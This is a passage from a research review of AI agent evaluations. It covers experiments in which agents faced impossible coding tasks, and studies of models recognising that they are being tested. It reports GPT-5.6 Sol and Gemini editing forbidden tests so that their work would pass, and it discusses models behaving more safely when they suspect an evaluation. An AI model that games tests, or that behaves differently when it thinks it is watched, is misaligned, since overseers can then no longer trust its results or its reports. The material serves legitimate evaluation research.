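| False claim of permission | 52 | 3 |

All three forbidden edits were in the last row, which would happen less than 2% of the time if they were distributed at random among the 202 runs. This suggests that the false permission mattered, although the runs share seven tasks and aren't fully independent. The two rows about another agent are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the sentence about what happened to that agent's edit. But neither row has any forbidden edits, so the comparison can't show whether punishment makes a difference.

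GPT-5.6 Sol made two of the three edits, both in the seven runs where it had unrestricted editing tools. It made none in the seven runs where the tools made editing more laborious. A split at least this lopsided would happen by chance almost a quarter of the time. The difference was larger in its written reasoning, where it considered the edit a real option in five of the seven runs with unrestricted tools and one of the seven others. Zhang treats even this difference as only an association, because the unrestricted tools also let the agent do more overall.

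Gemini made the third edit and restored the test on its next turn. Zhang detected the edit by recording every change as the agent worked. Inspecting only the finished files would not have revealed it.

The wording of the instructions mainly affected how the runs ended. With Zhang's strict wording, Fable reported the problem to a person in all 53 runs. With the wording from ImpossibleBench, the benchmark that supplied the tasks, it did so in 6 of 28. That version tells the agent to stop if a test is flawed, and Fable mostly stopped. Fable never edited a test under either wording, so a count of forbidden edits would miss the difference in reporting, which could matter a great deal to someone who needs to know that a test is broken.

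These results don't give a general rate of cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on enough of METR's tasks to make its score on them unreliable. Zhang's tasks pointed out the forbidden option, so they can't show how often an agent would think of it unprompted. The counts for each condition cover forbidden edits and the agents' reactions, but not how often the agents fixed the real bug.

### When an agent recognises the test

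In some of Zhang's runs, Gemini described the news of another agent's edit as a "tempting trap". An agent that suspects a trap may behave well for that reason, and might behave differently when it believes nobody is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that the error can also go the other way, because a model may behave badly when it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

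*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) also measures this effect with paired prompts, which are identical except for a short added note. A note announcing a formal safety evaluation raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by 13.8 percentage points compared with a note describing ordinary use. A note saying that the provider logs responses to improve its service raised it by only 2.5 points, so monitoring alone explains little of the effect. The evaluation note also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 3.9 points. An evaluator who announced the test would therefore find these models safer and less helpful than they are in ordinary use.

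If recognition changed every answer by the same amount, it would cancel out in a paired test, because both versions of a question come from the same test. But there are at least three ways in which it might not cancel:

- Recognition can change how much weight a model gives to each consideration. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) found that a one-sentence announcement changed both models' overall willingness to start a war and the decision rule behind it. The effect of any one feature may then be different in a test.
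- One version may look more like a test than the other. A false claim of permission is more suspicious than no claim, so an agent may be most careful in exactly the version that should tempt it.
- Recognition can suppress the behaviour entirely. If an agent would cheat in 10% of ordinary runs and 30% of runs under pressure, but never cheats when it suspects a test, the paired test will show a difference of zero.

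Telling a model that it is in real use does not reliably make it rate an evaluation as unlikely. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models that were told this still gave a 15% to 55% probability that they were being evaluated, partly because of the style of the prompts.

Other evidence indicates that recognising a test often matters less than this suggests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models behave much the same when they remark that they are in a test. The two findings are compatible, since a model may read an experimenter's announcement, unlike its own passing suspicion, as a request to be careful. But the same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared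 to recognise the evaluation.

Of the four studies, the objection is most serious for Zhang's, where capable models faced an obvious moral choice. Test recognition is a weak explanation for the extra searches in Yang and colleagues' study, because agents trained without tags took the same test and hardly reacted to the tags, so recognition would have to affect only the agents that had seen the tag in training. It also doesn't plausibly explain why a robot reaches for the wrong object. An agent's suspicion that it is being tested generally casts more doubt on its good behaviour than on its flaws, unless it misbehaves because it thinks the situation isn't real.

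An inspector can check for the problem by repeating a paired test with different wording, with and without an announcement, to see whether the difference between the paired versions changes. An inspector can also look inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined distinguish internally between evaluation and ordinary use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users.

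These internal measurements also depend on wording. The usual method takes the average difference in a model's internal activity between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that don't. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) shows that rewording these prompts can change which of two models appears more aware of being tested. Averaging over many wordings corrects this, but adding more test questions doesn't.
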